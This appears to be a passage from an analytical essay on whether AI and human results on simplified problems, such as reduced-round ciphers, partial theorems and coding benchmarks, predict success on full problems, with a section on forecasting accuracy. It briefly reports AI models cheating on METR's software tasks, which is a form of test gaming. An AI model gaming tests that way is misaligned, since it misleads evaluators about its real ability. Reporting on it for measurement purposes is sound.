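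Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate also rests partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, so it can't independently confirm that benchmarks reflect real work.

By late 2026 the gap was still visible in at least one kind of office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organization expects of an employee. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis study co-authors write that researchers still need to measure how quickly agents can overcome these limits, and they plan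 to repeat the test regularly.

### Do simplified tests rank models correctly?

In METR's study, the tests ranked the models in roughly the same order as the maintainers' standard did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first by both, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was last or tied for last. The tests were less reliable for models with similar scores. They put GPT-5 second, just ahead of Claude Opus 4, but GPT-5 tied for last by the maintainers' standard, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. A company choosing between GPT-5 and Opus 4 by test scores alone might have picked the model whose code needed more repair.

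The ranking of models also depends on which tests are combined. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

Cheating makes scores even harder to compare, much as sorting the wins on CryptanalysisBench by cause changed the order of the models. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own software tasks in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if every attempt with cheating counts as a failure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

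Even when tests rank two models correctly, the better model may not make much difference in practice. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and developers who had been using it in Anthropic's coding tool went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8, until July 1. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports that Yining Hua of Harvard used this as a natural experiment. Hua found that losing the better model barely changed how much of the developers' work was merged, while starting to use a coding agent at all had a much larger effect.

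Hua's study and METR's measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with METR's speed-up of 1.8 times. METR compared Fable 5 with an older model than Opus 4.8 and gave everyone the same demanding task. Hua's developers chose their own work, and for less than three weeks they may have put off the jobs that needed Fable 5.

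## What the cases share, and how far each should move a forecast

Automatic tests leave out part of what makes programming hard, much as the 250-entry dictionary left out most of what makes translation hard. But Georgetown later dropped the 1954 method, while coding models took about a year to do as well by the maintainers' stricter standard as they had on the tests. The table compares the eight cases, with separate rows where one case includes several results.

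| Result | What people made easier | Did that remove the core difficulty? | Can anyone compute the cost at full size? | Could people run and check it? | What followed, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1954 | Vocabulary, choice of sentences | Yes | No | Yes, on prepared sentences | Other methods rivaled professionals after about 70 years |
| Dota 2, one against one, 2017 | Teammates, choice of heroes | Yes | No | Yes | Similar training beat the world champions in 20 months, with 17 heroes |
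| Rubik's cube hand, 2019 | Sensors, a conventional solver | No, the hand was real | No | Yes, in ten attempts | OpenAI left robotics within two years |
| Go on a 9×9 board, 2009 | Board size | Yes | No | Yes | Full board after six and a half years, with neural networks added |
| Human attacks on reduced-round ciphers | Rounds | It varied | Rarely | Sometimes | DES: a full attack on paper in a year; AES-128: none practical in 28 years |
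| Claude on seven-round AES, July 2026 | Three rounds, supply of messages | Probably | No | Only in parts | Nothing on ten rounds by December |
| HAWK-256, July 2026 | Key size | No | Yes | Yes | Designers withdrew HAWK in 17 hours |
| Lattice algorithm, November 2026 | Keys far larger than real ones | Yes | Yes, over 2^1000 operations | Experts could only review it | No practical attack so far |
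| CryptanalysisBench variants, July 2026 | Key sizes, rounds | Often | Rarely | Yes | Another company's model broke three full designs in four months |
| Navier–Stokes with a force, September 2026 | An outside force | Partly | Not applicable | Yes, by computer | Unforced proof in ten weeks, by another method |
| Partial Riemann theorems, August and October 2026 | Share or location of the zeros | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Full proof in November, mostly by another method |
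| Coding and research tasks | Scoring | Partly | No | Yes | In coding, maintainers' approval lagged by 7 to 15 months |

### What went with carrying over

HAWK is the only case where success on the small version settled the question about the real one almost at once. The smaller key kept the core difficulty, and cryptographers could calculate how much computation the attack would need at other sizes. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes for HAWK-256 on a 96-core server. If every step takes equally long, the same server would need nearly 4 billion years for HAWK-512, even on the lowest estimate of 2^81 steps. The result still applied to HAWK-512 because its designers had intended an attack to require 2^128 steps.

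If we can calculate how much computation a method would need on the full problem, we don't have to guess whether it carries over. For the November lattice algorithm, the calculation showed that breaking real keys is far from feasible. Being able to do the calculation doesn't make a method more likely to carry over.

Partial theorems often include a number that seems to show how far they are from the full theorem. According to 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof ruled out zeros beyond 7/8 on the horizontal axis, a quarter of the way from the edge at 1 to the critical line at ½. The full proof came 45 days later, even though three-quarters of the work remained by this measure.

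Methods usually stalled when the easier version removed the core difficulty. Dota 2 is the main exception, apparently because as the problem grew, OpenAI's training needed more computation, which the company could buy. Garvin's program, by contrast, needed a linguist to prepare every new combination of words. Small-board Go was in between, since faster computers helped but programs also needed a new way to judge a position.

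This rule doesn't separate DES from AES, since experts removed rounds from both and more computation would have helped with both.

Being able to run a result was no guide to whether it would carry over. IBM's program ran in front of reporters.

Mathematics is the clearest exception to the pattern, because full proofs followed within months even though the earlier methods mostly did not carry over. After 1954, people took decades to invent the next method, whereas in 2026 the same AI systems that had produced the partial theorems could go on to try other approaches.

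Several of the 2026 successes also combined existing tools. Green stresses on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the HAWK attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and applies well-known tools more thoroughly than people had. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' first responses to OpenAI's October 6 release. In it, Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from another field. OpenAI's model used Sauer's trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". Tim Santens had thought of the quasi-Riemann result as "complete science fiction".

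So one useful question is whether a combination of known tools might solve the full problem. It easily might for a little-studied scheme, but specialists have been trying such combinations on full AES since the 1990s. Green also compares working with these models to wading in a pond where the bottom drops away suddenly, and says the drop-off keeps moving outward. A test of where a model gets stuck may therefore be out of date within months.

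### Selection

The table can't show how often results carry over, because cases with memorable outcomes are more likely to be in it. People still discuss the 1954 demonstration because its sequel was so disappointing, and they will remember the partial Riemann theorems because a proof followed. Few people write about the many other demonstrations that led to something unremarkable.

Failures also tend to go unpublished. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, each of which it had spent less than $2,000 on. Nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, pointed out that OpenAI had not reported how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. If the model solved one problem in ten, each solution cost up to $20,000 when the failed attempts are included.

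For the October 6 release, we do know how many problems the model tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or 9.3%. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and 27% solved special cases, which are weakened versions. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried, which gives a very different impression of the work than "372 problems" does. A mathematician would still be delighted to solve 6% of the major open problems in the field, particularly at an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result.

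OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with summaries of what the model had tried. For the others, outsiders can't tell how much guidance the prompts contained.

It also matters who chose the weakened version. Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences their program would translate, and OpenAI set the rules for its Dota 2 matches. HAWK's designers had set HAWK-256 as a challenge for attackers, so Anthropic couldn't have picked a conveniently weak size. The seven-round AES attack is in between. People at Anthropic chose the cipher and the number of rounds, but Claude had to beat a record that earlier papers had set for seven rounds.

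Later evidence can sometimes test a suspicion about selection. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from the questions Erdős left behind, so it was reasonable to wonder whether AI was good only at problems of that type. Two months later, OpenAI's release covered 17 fields, by 机器之心's count. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%, which is evidence against another suspicion, that AI mostly finds counterexamples because a computer can search for them.

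The best check on selection bias is a list of problems that the AI companies didn't choose. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and at least 70 times the average rate for that period. The post also found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Well-known problems may still suit AI better than obscure ones, since more people have written about them.

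### The forecasters' record

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that something they expected in six months would typically have taken between six and 18 months.

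The Forecasting Research Institute scored an older set of predictions, which it had gathered in 2022 from 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. By 2025 it knew the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions. The table combines examples from Todd and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the IMO by July 2025? | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It did |
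| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When will AI solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium problem? | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
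| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 | 0.32 million tons (superforecasters), 0.60 million (experts) | 0.01 million tons |

The last two rows show that these forecasters expected too much progress on hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't generally pessimistic about technology. On four questions about AI, including the olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

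Those four outcomes should count for little more than one piece of evidence for the experts' view of AI, because faster progress in language models explains all four. On each question, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the outcomes as independent. The same caution applies to several successes by the same model.

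Todd's worst miss involved inferring from results on weakened problems how AI would do on the hard ones. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. Todd, who was on the panel, put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. One reason was that FrontierMath's problems have known answers, and Todd suspected a wide gap between solving those and having new insights. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey closed. Todd was right to discount results on a weakened version, but the discount was far too large. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

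Todd also recognized two errors in reading trends. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a recent speed-up would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. And at low scores, doublings are a better guide to progress than points gained, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute's results support taking trends seriously. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities.

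Overclaiming has a longer history. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) begins with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

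The archive lists only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often such predictions fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes successes, but covers the "loudest" predictions. By September, five of its forecasts had been settled, and only the one about IMO gold had come true. The four misses were about radiologists, AI writing 90% of code, AI smarter than any human, and AI agents joining the workforce. One success in five is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%.

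Optimistic forecasts have been more accurate recently, though they still overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%, which means that the progress they expected in 12 months takes 16. Their scenario underestimated revenue, giving the leading AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic had about $65 billion according to Todd's figures.

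Overestimates and underestimates of AI have mostly concerned different things. People have tended to overestimate how soon AI would replace workers or match general human intelligence. In recent years they have underestimated its results on tasks with a clear test of success, including full problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts of little effect on jobs and economic growth have held up so far, as Todd notes. Chess is an exception, because it has a clear test of success and Simon and Newell's forecast was still decades too early. The recent record is a reason to expect faster progress on checkable problems now, but that pattern may not last.

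### One attack, two forecasts

Suppose someone in late July 2026 has just heard about Claude's seven-round AES attack, knows nothing else from the announcement, and wants to update two forecasts. The first is that somebody will break full AES in practice within five years. The second is that AI will set new records for attacks on at least three other ciphers within a year. The figures below are illustrative.

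Start with the break of full AES, and put its chance before the news at 1 in 10,000. If AES is going to fall within five years, the chance of seeing a modest speed-up at seven rounds by now might be 30%. If it isn't, the chance might be 20%, because people had improved such attacks before. Anthropic itself called the attack an expected result, since it extends a long line of similar work. The likelihood ratio is 30/20, or 1.5:

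1/9,999 × 1.5 = 1.5/9,999

The chance rises from 0.01% to 0.015%.

For the new records, start at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. If AI is about to set several records, it must already be good at cryptanalysis, so the chance that it would have beaten the AES record by now might be 40%. If it isn't, the chance might be only 4%. The ratio is 10:

1/4 × 10 = 10/4

The chance rises from 20% to 71%. The next table varies the inputs.

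| Forecast | Chance before | Likelihood ratio | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical break of full AES in five years | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| | 0.01% | 5 | 0.05% |
| | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| | 1% | 5 | 4.8% |
| New records on three other ciphers in a year | 5% | 3 | 14% |
| | 5% | 10 | 34% |
| | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| | 20% | 10 | 71% |

For full AES, the starting chance matters much more than the ratio. Two people who start at 0.01% and 1% will still disagree by a factor of about 100 after the news if they use the same ratio. A ratio of 5 would be hard to defend because reduced-round attacks revealed so little about the fate of the five AES finalists.

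The ratio for the new records is lower if they were selected from many attempts. Suppose Anthropic had tried ten ciphers and announced only its best result. If the attempts were independent, a weak system with a 4% chance on each cipher would have about a 34% chance of at least one success, and a strong system with a 40% chance on each would have more than a 99% chance. The ratio would fall from 10 to about 3, and a forecast that started at 20% would rise to 43% rather than 71%. Knowing how many targets a company tried can therefore matter as much as understanding the attack.

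Forecasters who gave low probabilities to AI's recent successes should probably have given the new records a starting chance above 5%. Their earlier underestimates are a much weaker reason to start higher on full AES. A mathematical conjecture is normally either true or false, so a capable enough system might find a proof one way or the other. But a practical attack on AES may not exist, in which case no improvement in AI will find one.

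Anthropic had already reported in the same announcement that Claude also improved attacks on three other ciphers, LEA, Serpent and Salsa20. If only later announcements count, there were at least two by early December: MiniMax's attack on ARADI and Meta's on AEGIS-128L, although Meta's only detects a pattern. Full AES was no closer to a practical break.

### Rough sizes for the other updates

Answering the same questions gives a rough likelihood ratio for a result from each case. In the table, "little" means a ratio below 2, "some" means 2 to 5, and "a lot" means more than 5. The entries are judgments, and someone who knows a field well might move one up or down a step.

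| Result | The full problem will soon give way | The system has the skill people credited it with | Later systems will go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1954 | Little | Little | Little |
| Dota 2, one against one | Some | Little | Some |
| A new human attack on reduced-round AES | Little | Not in question | Not applicable |
| Claude on seven-round AES | Little | A lot | Some |
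| HAWK-256 | A lot | A lot | Some |
| Genuine wins on CryptanalysisBench variants | Little | Some | Some |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Some | A lot | A lot |
| A high score on SWE-bench Verified | Some | Some | Some |

Nobody can recover a full-size HAWK key, so for HAWK "give way" means that the full-size scheme falls well short of its promised security. The Dota 2 program's rating for skill is "little" because visitors to the tournament found ways to beat it within days.

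The quasi-Riemann proof should move forecasts about later systems "a lot", mainly because it came so soon after Claude's bound on the zeros and the Navier–Stokes proof. Without those earlier results, its rating would have been "some".
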